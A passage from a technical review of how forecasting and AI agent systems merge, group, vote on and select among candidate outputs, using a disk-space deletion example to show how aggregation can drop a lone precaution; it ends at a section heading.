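On nuScenes, merging had a lower error and a lower miss rate than greedy selection. On the Waymo data, it cut the error by more than half, from 10.99 to 4.97 metres, but raised the miss rate from 0.695 to 0.757. This can happen because averaging brings the worst predictions closer to the truth but can make the best ones less accurate. For example, suppose a prediction counts as a miss when it is off by more than 3 metres, and greedy selection is off by 1, 15 and 17 metres in three cases. Its average error is 11 metres,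 with two misses. If merging is off by 5 metres every time, its average error is less than half as large, but all three cases are misses.

Merging had a higher miss rate than greedy selection only with Wayformer on the Waymo data. With the other two forecasters, merging lowered both error and miss rate on both datasets. Non-maximum suppression had a lower miss rate than merging in four of the six combinations of forecaster and dataset, but merging always had the lower error. The choice between these two methods therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about the typical distance or about having one accurate path on the list.

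Another remedy keeps all 64 paths and corrects their probabilities. Wu and colleagues briefly retrained the part of the model that assigns these probabilities, so that each recorded drive counted toward all nearby paths in proportion to how well they fit it. For Wayformer on nuScenes, this cut the error of greedy selection from 8.29 to 5.70 metres and its miss rate from 0.712 to 0.651. On the Waymo data, the error fell only slightly, and the miss rate rose. They recommend training a model for the desired number of paths when that number is fixed, merging paths when it has to stay flexible and accuracy matters most, and correcting the probabilities when speed matters most.

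None of these scores measures danger. A miss may be a car that stops 5 metres further along an empty lane than in any of the predictions, which would not change the plan. A set of paths can also score well on distance but be wrong about which car goes first at a junction.

### Which car goes first

Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, measured the order of the cars directly. They called a pair of vehicles in nuScenes safety-critical if the two started on different paths and later occupied the same stretch of road, arriving no more than six seconds apart. Of 16,756 possible pairs in the recordings, 351 qualified, and 41 of these were in the test set.

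Each interaction has two possible modes, depending on which car passes first. The team identified the mode by whether the line between the two cars turns clockwise or counterclockwise, which depends on which car yields. Small differences in speed and position don't change this direction. To find which modes were still feasible at a given moment, the team simulated one car accelerating while the other slowed down, then the reverse, and ruled out any version that ended in a collision. They evaluated the forecasts up to the point where only one order was possible.

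AgentFormer, a forecaster that predicts all the vehicles in a scene together, produced five predictions at each time-step. At least one of them had the true order in 89.3% of time-steps. In 69.8%, however, the five omitted an order that was still feasible. Hugenholtz and colleagues compared this with two simple reference models:

| Model | Most likely prediction has the true order | Some prediction has the true order | A feasible order is missing |
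|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% |

The constant-velocity model assumes that every car keeps its present speed and heading. It makes only one prediction, so it always omits the alternative order, but that prediction had the right order more often than AgentFormer's most likely one. In most of these encounters, the cars' current motion determines the outcome. The oracle is given each car's route but not its speed, and is meant to cover all the feasible orders. It misses some because it makes only five predictions, while the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of interacting cars. It keeps the five combinations with the highest average speed and drops those in which cars slow down most.

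Hugenholtz and colleagues caution that omitting an unlikely mode is often harmless, so the 69.8% should not be read as the share of forecasts that were unsafe. Their measure ignores both the likelihood of the missing mode and the severity of its consequences. The omissions also became more frequent as the encounter approached, when one order had often become very unlikely. It is more worrying that in 4.9% of the interactions, or two out of 41, none of AgentFormer's five predictions had the true order even just before it became inevitable, though that share is uncertain with so few interactions. AgentFormer produces its five predictions directly, so the study measures what a short list covers, not what a grouping step removes from a longer one.

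The study does show that distance is a poor substitute for this kind of check. Over all the test scenes, the best of AgentFormer's five joint predictions ended 6.48 metres from the truth on average, compared with 8.41 metres for the oracle. A developer who chose by distance would pick AgentFormer, although the oracle never missed the true order in the critical encounters. (The oracle had an unfair advantage there, since it knew the routes and its designers built it for that purpose.)

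### Grouping text by meaning

Sentences have no end points to compare, so a system that groups an agent's proposals needs another way to decide which ones are alike. One common test puts two texts in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that each follows from the other. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers use such groups to measure a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and seeing how widely they spread over the groups.

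Applied strictly, this test would keep the two options in the disk-space example separate. "Delete the folder after checking for another backup" implies a deletion, at least when the check succeeds, but "delete the folder" doesn't imply a check. Practical versions are often looser. *VISTA* (2026) instructs a language model to compare the core claims and ignore differences in "wording or detail level". *Calibrated?* (2026) groups medical answers that differ only in minor wording, order or the amount of explanation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a language model ignore expressions of doubt, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" is grouped with "Paris is the capital city of France".

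These instructions make sense for factual questions, where the goal is to see whether a model keeps giving the same answer. They are riskier for actions. A model could easily treat deletion as the core claim and "after checking for another backup" as a detail of how to delete. It would then put all 11 candidates in one group, and the agent would see unanimous support for deletion, including from the candidate that proposed the check.

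VISTA's procedure can also merge different options through intermediate texts. It links every pair of texts that passes the test, then groups all texts connected by a chain of links. Suppose a judge accepts "delete the folder" as equivalent to "delete the folder, which should have a copy elsewhere", and accepts the latter as equivalent to "make sure there is a copy elsewhere, then delete the folder". The first and last texts end up in the same group even if the judge would reject them as a pair.

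The other common approach compares embeddings and groups texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a design for business software. Several models carry out the same small task, and the system clusters their outputs and takes its answer from the largest cluster. The design assumes that each task has one correct output, which is true of extracting a figure from a contract but not of deciding how careful to be.

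Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested embedding and entailment models on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. In one test they changed only the key fact in correct answers, as in "the capital is Madrid" for "the capital is Paris". A general-purpose embedding model gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, so it tended to merge answers that conflict. Another test paired short and long versions of the same correct answer. Models trained to recognise entailment scored those pairs at only 0.29, so they tended to split answers that agree. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives one example from another embedding model, in which two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

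*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), which examines agent systems that use embedding similarity to gate decisions, found that embeddings do reflect a reversal of meaning, but that shared words outweigh it in ordinary text. People usually reverse a decision by adding or changing a word or two, whereas a full restatement replaces most of the words. Under those natural conditions, reversing a decision moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of between 2.6 and 10.3. When the experiment varied meaning and word overlap separately, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

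A precaution is usually an addition of this sort. "Delete the old backup folder" and "delete the old backup folder after checking for another copy" share five of their ten distinct words. "Free up space by removing last year's archive" means the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it. A measure that compares wording would therefore tend to group the plain deletion with the deletion that includes a check and separate it from its own paraphrase, which combines both failures in the traffic examples.

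That is an inference from tests on factual answers and reversed decisions. There appears to be no published test of whether semantic clustering separates an action from the same action with a precaution, such as "delete" from "delete after checking the backup". Clustering could do better than these tests suggest, because a capable language model with clear instructions may easily distinguish the two.

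However, language models do not always group the same items in the same way. *AgentGrad* (2026), a method for improving prompts, had a model cluster the same items five times for each of two benchmarks. Agreement between runs was 0.515 for one benchmark and 0.412 for the other, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Calibrated?* describes the grouping of open-ended answers as "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings can be valid at different levels of detail. A reasonable grouping is enough for measuring uncertainty, but an agent could keep or lose a check depending on which level of detail the model uses.

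### Groups of one

Even a correctly separated option can be lost because its group is small. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) clusters agents' outputs to find out why some runs fail. In one example, 98 decisions from an access-control agent fell into a group of 58 that allowed access under a certain rule, a group of 37 refusals, and three groups of one, which the analysis treated as negligible. Without correct answers to compare with, nobody can tell whether any of the three mattered. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which studies how agents' actions relate to their success, includes a baseline that groups similar steps using the HDBSCAN algorithm. The baseline sets the minimum group size to five, so a step that occurred only once or twice and resembled nothing else could not form a group.

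Minimum group sizes make sense for finding patterns, since most isolated outputs are noise. But in a pool of 11, a minimum of five would remove even an option with four votes.

Groups of one also contain information about what the pool is missing. McCabe and colleagues borrow a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of species they haven't yet seen from the number they have seen exactly once. If n samples contain k different options, of which f appear only once, the estimated total number of options is

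k × n / (n − f).

The disk-space pool has n = 11, k = 2 and f = 1, which gives an estimate of 2.2. This suggests that drawing more samples may produce another option. If the grouping step merges the check with deletion, k becomes 1, f becomes 0 and the estimate falls to 1, so the pool looks complete as well as unanimous. An estimate from 11 samples is rough, but a developer could use it to decide when to draw more, provided the groups are right.

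### Measuring distance by consequences

The examples so far point to the same remedy, which is to treat two candidates as duplicates when they lead to similar results, whatever their wording or geometry. For an agent's actions, this is easy to define. Write L(a, s) for the loss from option a in scenario s. The distance between options a and b is then the largest difference in their losses across the scenarios:

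D(a, b) = maximum over s of |L(a, s) − L(b, s)|.

Here are four options for the disk-space request, with the same invented costs as before and 8 units for interrupting the user:

| Option | Loss if another backup exists | Loss if this is the only backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0 | 1,000 |
| Delete the folder, then check for another backup | 5 | 1,005 |
| Check for another backup, then delete if there is one | 5 | 5 |
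| Ask the user | 8 | 8 |

Deleting and deleting before checking are 5 units apart, and checking before deleting and asking the user are 3 apart. But checking before deleting and deleting before checking are 1,000 apart, although they're described in mostly the same words. Merging options no more than 10 units apart therefore produces one group that risks the backup and one that doesn't.

This distance also limits how much grouping can change the loss. Suppose every option in a group is within 10 units of its representative. Replacing any option with the representative changes the loss by at most 10 units in each scenario. The expected loss is an average over scenarios, so it also changes by at most 10, whatever their probabilities are. This guarantee requires comparing each option directly with the representative. Linking options in chains, as VISTA does, breaks the guarantee because each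 link can add another 10 units. The representative should also be a real candidate, not an average, because a mixture of "ask" and "delete" is as unusable as a path through an obstacle.

An agent can group scenarios in the same way, with the roles reversed. Two scenarios belong together when every available action has a similar loss in both. If the check would find a second backup either in the cloud or on an external drive, the agent can group those two scenarios and should add their probabilities. It has to keep separate the scenario in which this folder is the only backup. Planners need to make this separation before they weight rare scenarios by their consequences.

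Developers seldom have a table of losses, but some systems can compare the effects of options directly. OpenAI's programming-contest system grouped programs by their outputs on test inputs, and an agent's developer could run candidate commands on a disposable copy of the files and compare what each one changes. This kind of comparison can separate options only if their effects differ in the situations it includes. If the table above lacked its last column, the "delete" and "check first" options would be 5 units apart, and the system would merge them.

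Where nobody can run the candidates, the system can replace the losses with a few questions about each candidate: whether it changes anything the agent can't restore, whether it looks or asks first, and which files, accounts or people it affects. The system would group candidates by wording only if the answers match. *SAG-Agent* (2025), an agent for strategy games, has similar instructions. Its model may merge actions that do the same thing in different words, but not actions with different functions or intentions, even if they seem related. *CausalPlan* (2025) is stricter. It merges only commands whose names differ just in format, such as capital letters and brackets, and adds up their probabilities. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) covers only multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, where software can determine whether two answers are equivalent. Stricter rules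 merge fewer distinct options but leave more equivalent ones separate, so they suit agents with a short list of possible commands better than agents that write free text.

A developer can also train the similarity measure. Hoche and colleagues trained a small embedding model to place correct answers to the same question close together and wrong answers further away. Replacing the usual comparison with this model improved methods for detecting wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests. *Divergent Paths* proposes to learn a representation of an agent's whole run that predicts whether the run succeeds. A developer could train a similar model for precautions on the results of actions, but would need examples of the rare losses. If a second backup exists in 98 cases out of 100, deleting without checking and checking first will nearly always end equally well in the training data, and the model will learn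 to treat them as the same.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* suggests testing any similarity measure on pairs of proposals with the same consequences and pairs with different ones. Each set should include pairs that share most of their words and pairs that share few. A good measure would merge "delete the old backup folder" with "free up space by removing last year's archive", and keep both separate from a version that checks before deleting anything.

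## Choosing by majority vote

Once a system has grouped its candidates, it can choose among them by majority vote. When the candidates are one model's answers to a question, researchers call this *self-consistency*. The system ignores the reasoning behind each answer and counts only the answers. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, describe it as standard practice for reasoning tasks. It needs no answer key, training or second model, and it often improves accuracy substantially. The small Qwen3 model, for example, gained ten percentage points on AIME25.

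### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a group's vote is more reliable than one member's judgement. Suppose that n voters, an odd number, choose between two answers, and that each voter is right with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that more than half of them are right is

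P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is 60%, a vote among three is right 65% of the time, a vote among 11 is right 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If p is 40%, the same votes are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time. The theorem therefore has two conditions: the voters must be better than chance, and their errors must be independent.

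When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. A model that is right 40% of the time can still gain from voting if its errors are spread over many different wrong answers. Adding votes makes the vote more likely to pick whatever answer the model gives most often, much as lowering the temperature would.

For *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assembled 24,860 multiple-choice safety questions from legal materials, mostly from mainland China and Hong Kong, on subjects such as public safety, domestic violence, housing and privacy. They compared a single answer from each of 20 models with a majority vote among five answers from the same model. Voting raised the average accuracy of 18 models. Vicuna-7B, an older model whose answers varied widely, gained the most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always repeated its answer, so its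 score hardly changed.

The exceptions fit the theorem. Vicuna-13B, the weakest model, was right only 30% of the time, and voting lowered its score by 0.6 points. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points overall, reaching 81.2%, but lost 0.9 points on questions about domestic violence. At least one of GPT-4o's five answers was right for 87.6% of questions, so voting discarded some right answers. Even so, the results are good evidence that voting usually improves a model's answers about what is lawful and safe.

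### Seen more often, chosen less often

Take the disk-space request again, with a model that proposes the check in 10% of its samples and deletion in the other 90%. To win an outright majority in a pool of 11, meaning more than half the votes, the check has to appear at least six times. Condorcet's formula gives the probability of that, with p as the check's share of the samples:

| Number of samples | Chance that the check appears | Chance that it wins an outright majority |
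|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |
| 21 | 89% | 0.0001% |

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one includes the check, but less likely that a majority vote selects it. An agent that acts on a single sample runs the check in one request out of ten, while an agent that takes a majority vote among 11 samples runs it in about three out of 10,000.

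Voting increases the expected loss by less than one might expect from these figures. With the invented losses from earlier, deleting has an expected loss of 20 and checking has a loss of 5. Acting on a single sample then gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5, and voting raises this to almost 20. Most of the loss occurs because the model rarely proposes the check. But an agent that chose the check whenever the pool contained it would have an expected loss of about 9.7. Voting gives up that improvement, even though the system has already generated the extra samples.

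Voting also makes a precaution more likely when the model usually takes it. If 70% of the samples propose the check, a vote among 11 chooses it 92% of the time. The same vote would almost never choose a rare candidate that deletes the parent directory. Because voting favours common options, its effect on safety depends on whether the common option is the safe one.

### When the voters share a mistake

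Suppose three voters are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 90% of the time. But suppose 15% of the tasks contain a misleading log file that fools all three. To still average 80%, each voter must be right on 94% of the remaining tasks. The vote is then right on 99% of those tasks and none of the misleading ones, or 84% overall. Adding more voters who are fooled by the same log file can't raise this above 85%.

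Samples from a single model are especially prone to this. A model with an average accuracy of 60% might be right every time on 60% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest, and then voting would not improve its accuracy. When the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

Using models from several companies should reduce the overlap, but He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minority Sentinel* that this can't eliminate it, because the models learn from similar text by similar methods. They measured how often a vote among different models discards a right answer. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all fairly small models, answered 1,754 questions from six public tests of science, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Each model first answered alone, then read the others'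 arguments and could change its answer in two further rounds. The final answers then went to a vote.

On 686 questions, or 39%, two models outvoted the third. The outvoted answer was right in 175 of these cases, or 25.5%. Majority voting got 74.3% of all questions right. Choosing the right answer whenever any model gave it would have raised this to 84.3%.

In the other 511 splits, either the majority was right or neither answer was, so always choosing the minority answer would have made the results much worse. The minority was right in 47% of the splits on CommonsenseQA, where several answers can seem plausible, but in only 14% on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to.

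### Deciding when to overturn a vote

He et al. trained a classifier to find the split votes in which the minority was right. The classifier combines many small decision trees and uses 22 features from the record of each debate. Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it brought in new arguments and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the pattern of votes. The remaining eight come from GPT-4o, which grades the reasoning on each side without seeing the correct answer. The classifier estimates the probability that the minority is right, and the system overturns the vote only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

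The system overturned 48 majority votes, 39 correctly and nine wrongly, a precision of 81.2%. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points, about a sixth of the possible gain. All 11 reversals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were right, perhaps because arithmetic errors are easy to see in an argument. Seven of the nine wrong reversals were on science and mathematics questions from another test, MMLU, where the arguments for a wrong minority answer could be as firm as those for a correct one.

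These results somewhat overstate the gain, because He and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test using the same questions on which they report it. With one threshold for all six tests, the gain fell to 1.1 points. A developer would also need past disagreements with known answers.

He and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to read each debate and decide the answer itself. It recovered 70 right answers that the vote had discarded, many more than the classifier did, but overturned 94 votes that the team counts as correct. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with the majority vote alone, which the team attributes to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters.

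That may be part of the explanation, but the judge was not just guessing. Its reversals were right 42.7% of the time, compared with 25.5% for overturning votes at random. However, reversals have to be right more than half the time to raise accuracy, and the judge, unlike the classifier, had no threshold to stop it from overturning a vote when it was unsure. The judge's net loss may also be overstated. He et al. treat the majority as right in all 511 of the remaining splits, although both answers can be wrong when a question has more than two choices. Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy, so if 24 or more of the judge's 94 wrong reversals did this, its net loss would disappear.

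### Comparing the reasoning

A more direct approach is to examine the arguments themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree with a shared trunk and separate branches. At each fork, a language model compares the next few steps on every branch, checking facts, logic and assumptions, and picks the best-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained this auditor on forks where they knew which branch led to the right answer, and included cases with many different vote counts so that it couldn't learn to follow the majority.

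In one example, the agents calculated how much pizza a group would need. One line of reasoning mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another added a person who wasn't in the problem. Such errors are easy to see where the lines of reasoning diverge but hard to find in several complete solutions.

Across four ways of organising the agents and four tests, AgentAuditor beat voting by about 3.2 points on average. It recovered 65% of the right answers on GSM8K when the majority was wrong and a minority right, and it kept 97% of the right answers when the majority was correct. A language-model judge that read the full solutions recovered 7% and kept 90%, and AgentAuditor used a little over half as many tokens as the judge. AgentAuditor's advantage over voting shrank as the underlying model improved. It was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model and less than one point with Qwen-7B,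 which already got about 93% right by voting.

The merging step could be a weak point for agents' actions because it relies on embeddings, which can place "delete the folder" close to "delete the folder after checking for another backup". If it merged these into a single step, there would be no fork to examine.

Zhao and colleagues replace the vote with a model that writes a new answer. Their aggregator, AggLM, reads eight solutions and may adopt one, correct it or combine parts of several. They trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On AIME25, it got 50.0% right with solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, about four points more than voting. With solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, its lead over voting was only one point. The lead was largest when the most popular answer had few votes, and mostly disappeared when that answer had many.

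Zhao and colleagues trained their aggregator on every set of solutions in which the majority was wrong, plus half as many in which it was right. Training only on sets with a wrong majority reduced the AIME25 score to 46.1%, and including every set with a right majority reduced it to 46.7%. An aggregator apparently has to be trained both to choose a correct minority answer and to keep a correct majority answer.

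### Weighting and delegating votes

Other methods still count votes but give some more weight than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for models whose errors are independent. Suppose a question has K possible answers, and model i is right with probability xᵢ and otherwise equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. If an answer is correct, a model votes for it with probability xᵢ. If a particular other answer is correct, the model casts the same vote with probability (1 − xᵢ)/(K − 1). The ratio of these two probabilities measures how strongly the vote supports the answer. Independent evidence multiplies, so the logarithms add up, and the best weight for model i is

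wᵢ = log[(K − 1) × xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)].

With two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better model outweighs five of the weaker ones but not six. If all the models are equally accurate, they get equal weights and the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. Under these assumptions, no other rule that uses only the answers will be right more often.

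Developers often don't know how accurate each model is on their own tasks. Ai and colleagues estimate this from how often the models agree with one another over many questions, without needing to know the correct answers. Models that often agree with the rest get more weight, provided that all of them do better than chance. With four models, this raised accuracy on MMLU from 89.3% with plain voting to 90.4%. The gain was larger on questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, with accuracy rising from 17.2% to 24.8%. But the best of the four models scored 91.0% on the full test, so a developer who knew which one it was would have done better to use it alone.

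Sakai and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from Qwen3-1.7B, divided them into 16 groups of eight, and let the groups pass votes to one another. Each group gives part of its vote to its own most common answer, and a larger part when its eight samples agree. It passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning, as measured by embeddings. Those groups divide the votes they receive in the same way, and this continues until all the votes have gone to answers.

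In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten used unrelated arguments, while the six reasoned in much the same way. More than half of the weight that the ten passed on went to the six, and the right answer won by 8.9 to 7.1.

Sakai and colleagues also derive a condition for such reversals. Suppose k of n groups form the majority and m the minority. Let α be the share of its vote that a group keeps, and λ the share of what it passes on that goes to the other side. The minority wins when

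n × [λ₁(1 − α₁)/α₁ − λ₂(1 − α₂)/α₂] > k − m,

where 1 marks the majority and 2 the minority. The majority must hold its votes weakly and pass many of them across, while the minority passes few back. The formula treats all groups on one side as alike, but it still predicted the result for 96.5% of the contested questions on which one of the two leading answers won.

Under this condition, delegation would probably not save the check in the disk-space example either. If 11 groups divided ten to one, the majority would be safe whenever its groups kept at least 11/20, or 55%, of their votes. A model that treats deletion as routine would produce consistent groups, which keep most of their votes. Sakai and colleagues found the same weakness on an engineering question, where the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent than those with the right one.

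On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, delegation scored 42.2% and voting 40.7%. Among contested questions, only delegation was correct on 366 and only voting on 185. The baseline was a vote among the 16 groups, with ties marked as wrong. A plain vote among all 128 samples would have used some of the information that the groups discarded, so part of the gain may come from the choice of baseline.

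| Method | Test | Majority vote | With the method | Needs known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on debate records (He and colleagues) | Six question sets | 74.3% | 76.0% | Yes |
| Check at each fork in the reasoning (Yang and colleagues) | GSM8K, after a debate | 83.5% | 87.4% | Yes |
| Trained aggregator (Zhao and colleagues) | AIME25, Qwen3-1.7B | 45.9% | 50.0% | Yes |
| Weights from agreement (Ai and colleagues) | MMLU, four models | 89.3% | 90.4% | No |
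| Delegation (Sakai and colleagues) | MMLU-Pro | 40.7% | 42.2% | No |

The tests and models differ, so we can't use the rows to rank the methods. All the gains are modest, and the two methods that need no known answers had the smallest.

### When discussion removes the minority

Agents that talk before they decide can lose a minority view without any vote. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models discussed medical cases, taking turns to give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A fourth model supervised the discussion and wrote the final list. In a mixed team, the three discussing models were o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic.

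One patient, case HMS-12, had stretch marks, high levels of uric acid and blood fats, and several signs of kidney damage. The correct diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a disease that scars the kidney's filters. The model o4-mini ranked it first when working alone, and a team of three copies of o4-mini kept it first throughout. In the mixed team, o4-mini went first and again ranked it first. Gemini then moved it down to sixth, and Claude left it out. Both favoured hormonal or metabolic diseases, which also explained the stretch marks and blood fats. On its next turn, o4-mini dropped the diagnosis too, and it was missing from the final list of ten.

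The overall results nevertheless favour mixed teams. Over 498 rare-disease cases, the mixed team's list of ten included the correct diagnosis 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the best team from a single company and 56.4% for the best single model. On 165 complex case reports, the mixed team ranked the correct diagnosis first in 36.4% of cases, compared with 35.8% for the best single-company team, a difference of one case. In the smallest set, which had 40 cases, the mixed team solved nine that the best single model had missed and lost none that the model had solved. In the other sets it lost 7% to 14% of the cases, depending on the comparison, but gained at least as many. Avoiding mixed teams because of HMS-12 would therefore lose more correct diagnoses than it saved.

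The supervisor was told to drive consensus and to continue while any disagreement remained, which may have made such losses more likely. For the rare-disease cases, it was also not allowed to suggest tests. Ordering another test is the obvious cautious option for an unsure doctor, so the study can't show how a team would handle that option.

Requiring an agent to disagree can lower accuracy. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, ran GPT-5.1 on 302 cases. In one arrangement, an agent proposed a diagnosis, a critic had to find evidence against it however strong it was, the proposer replied, and a judge decided. This scored 27.3%, compared with 48.5% for a single agent. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the discussion in at least 44% of cases, and Almasoud found that the judge often rejected it after a plausible but irrelevant objection.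 The 27.3% includes half marks for near misses, so subtracting it from 44% doesn't give an exact count of rejected diagnoses. An arrangement in which one agent listed three diagnoses, a second cut them to two and a third chose one scored 50.0%.

### Errors with unequal costs

All these tests count errors equally. Suppose that ignoring a minority when it is right costs A, and following it when it is wrong costs B. If the minority is right with probability q, following it pays when q × A is greater than (1 − q) × B, which means when

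q > B / (A + B).

If the two errors are equally bad, q has to exceed 50%, the standard the GPT-4o judge failed to meet. In the disk-space example, A is 995 units and B is 5, so the break-even point is again 0.5%.

He and colleagues' counts show how much the ranking of methods can change with the harm assigned to mistakes. The table gives each method's net benefit compared with leaving every vote alone. One unit is the harm of wrongly overturning a vote. The harm values are invented, since quiz answers have no consequences.

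| Cost of ignoring a correct minority | Classifier | GPT-4o judge | Always follow the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | −24 | −336 |
| 3 | +108 | +116 | +14 |
| 10 | +381 | +606 | +1,239 |

The first row is the accuracy test, where the classifier does best. Once a missed minority answer is about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong reversal, the judge does better than the classifier, and above about four times, always following the minority is best. The classifier would do better in the lower rows with a lower threshold, because He and colleagues set the current one by treating both errors as equally bad.

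A single ratio can't be a general rule for agents, though, because the lone candidate may be the dangerous one. The system has to tell a lone precaution from a lone mistake by estimating the loss from each. Rules that let a single warning stop an action rely on the same distinction.

Accuracy tests can show how often a vote discards a right answer and how well another method recovers it, but not whether the recovered answers are the ones that matter. A system tuned on such tests may also learn to ignore precautions. Suppose an answer key for requests like the disk-space one marks whichever option turned out better. Deleting would be correct in 98% of cases, and a model that always proposed checking would be right in 2%. With two options, Ai and colleagues' formula would give that model a weight of −3.9, so its vote would count against checking. An aggregator trained with a reward of 1 for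 a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would learn to do much the same. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested options of this kind.

The nearest direct evidence comes from *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025). Three agents, all running on a small Llama model, answered questions about short texts and were supposed to decline when the text did not contain the answer. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely responses matched the reference, voting averaged 56.7 and rules that required agreement averaged 43.6. But the agreement rules did better on the questions without an answer, and requiring all three agents to agree gave the highest scores there. Stricter rules may simply have led the agents to decline more often, which would also explain their lower scores on questions that did have an answer. The better rule then depends on whether a made-up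 answer does more harm than a missing one.

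## Choosing with a scoring model

Unlike a majority vote, best-of-N selection can choose an option that appears in only a few samples. The selector may score each of the N candidates, pick the best one after reading them all, or compare them in pairs.

Suppose each of n samples proposes an option with probability p. A selector that ranks this option above all others chooses it whenever it appears, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the selector ranks it below all others, it chooses the option only when every sample proposes it, which has probability pⁿ. In the disk-space example, where 10% of samples propose the check, a selector that ranks checking first would choose it in 69% of requests with 11 samples. If 70% of samples proposed the check but the selector ranked deletion higher, it would choose the check in only 2% of requests, compared with 92% for a vote.

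Bhandari and colleagues give an example of each effect. In one task, the agent had to write a C program that did the same thing as a compiled one. At turn 47, six of the eight candidates kept analysing the compiled program, one checked for Python, and one began writing the C program. The selector picked the one that began writing, and the run passed. All four runs without a selector failed, and none wrote the required file. In another task, the agent had to merge user records and label conflicting values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Six of the eight candidates used those labels. The selector picked one that used "a", "b" and "c", mainly because that candidate also ran its script straight away. That run failed, although the same model without a selector passed all four times.

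### Whole attempts and single turns

A selector that chooses among whole attempts can compare their actual effects, and any damage an attempt does stays in its own copy of the environment. Choosing at every turn requires predicting the effects of each candidate action, because only the chosen one runs.

Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*. They used 80,000 recorded attempts at software problems to train a *critic*, a model that estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given action. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, their agent solved 22.8% without the critic, 32.4% when the critic chose among four actions at each turn, 37.6% when the critic chose among ten finished attempts, and 44.1% when the critic did both.

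They also varied what the critic rewarded. A solved problem counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, and the critic multiplies this by a discount factor γ for each remaining step. Suppose an agent can finish in k steps with a 60% chance of success, or take one more step to inspect something first and raise the chance to 65%. The critic scores these options 0.60 × γᵏ and 0.65 × γᵏ⁺¹, so inspecting first scores higher only if γ is above 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. With a lower γ, skipping the inspection scores higher, even though inspecting makes success more likely.

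In line with this pattern, the agent took more steps and solved more problems as γ approached 1. Zainullina and colleagues read the attempts and found that a longer horizon made the agent less likely to skip critical steps, such as testing or reproducing the reported fault. This is fairly direct evidence that the selector's objective affects whether it keeps preparatory steps, though they measured the benefit in problems solved rather than harm avoided.

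Scores for whole attempts can also be too close together to be very informative. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a language model score finished attempts, and improves its choices with finer scales, repeated scoring and separate criteria. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined this method's scores for 180 attempts at 36 tasks, each with both successful and failed attempts. Of these scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. With gaps this small, a slight scoring error can change which attempt is chosen, and the top score is weak evidence that the attempt is good enough to use.

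### Selecting for progress

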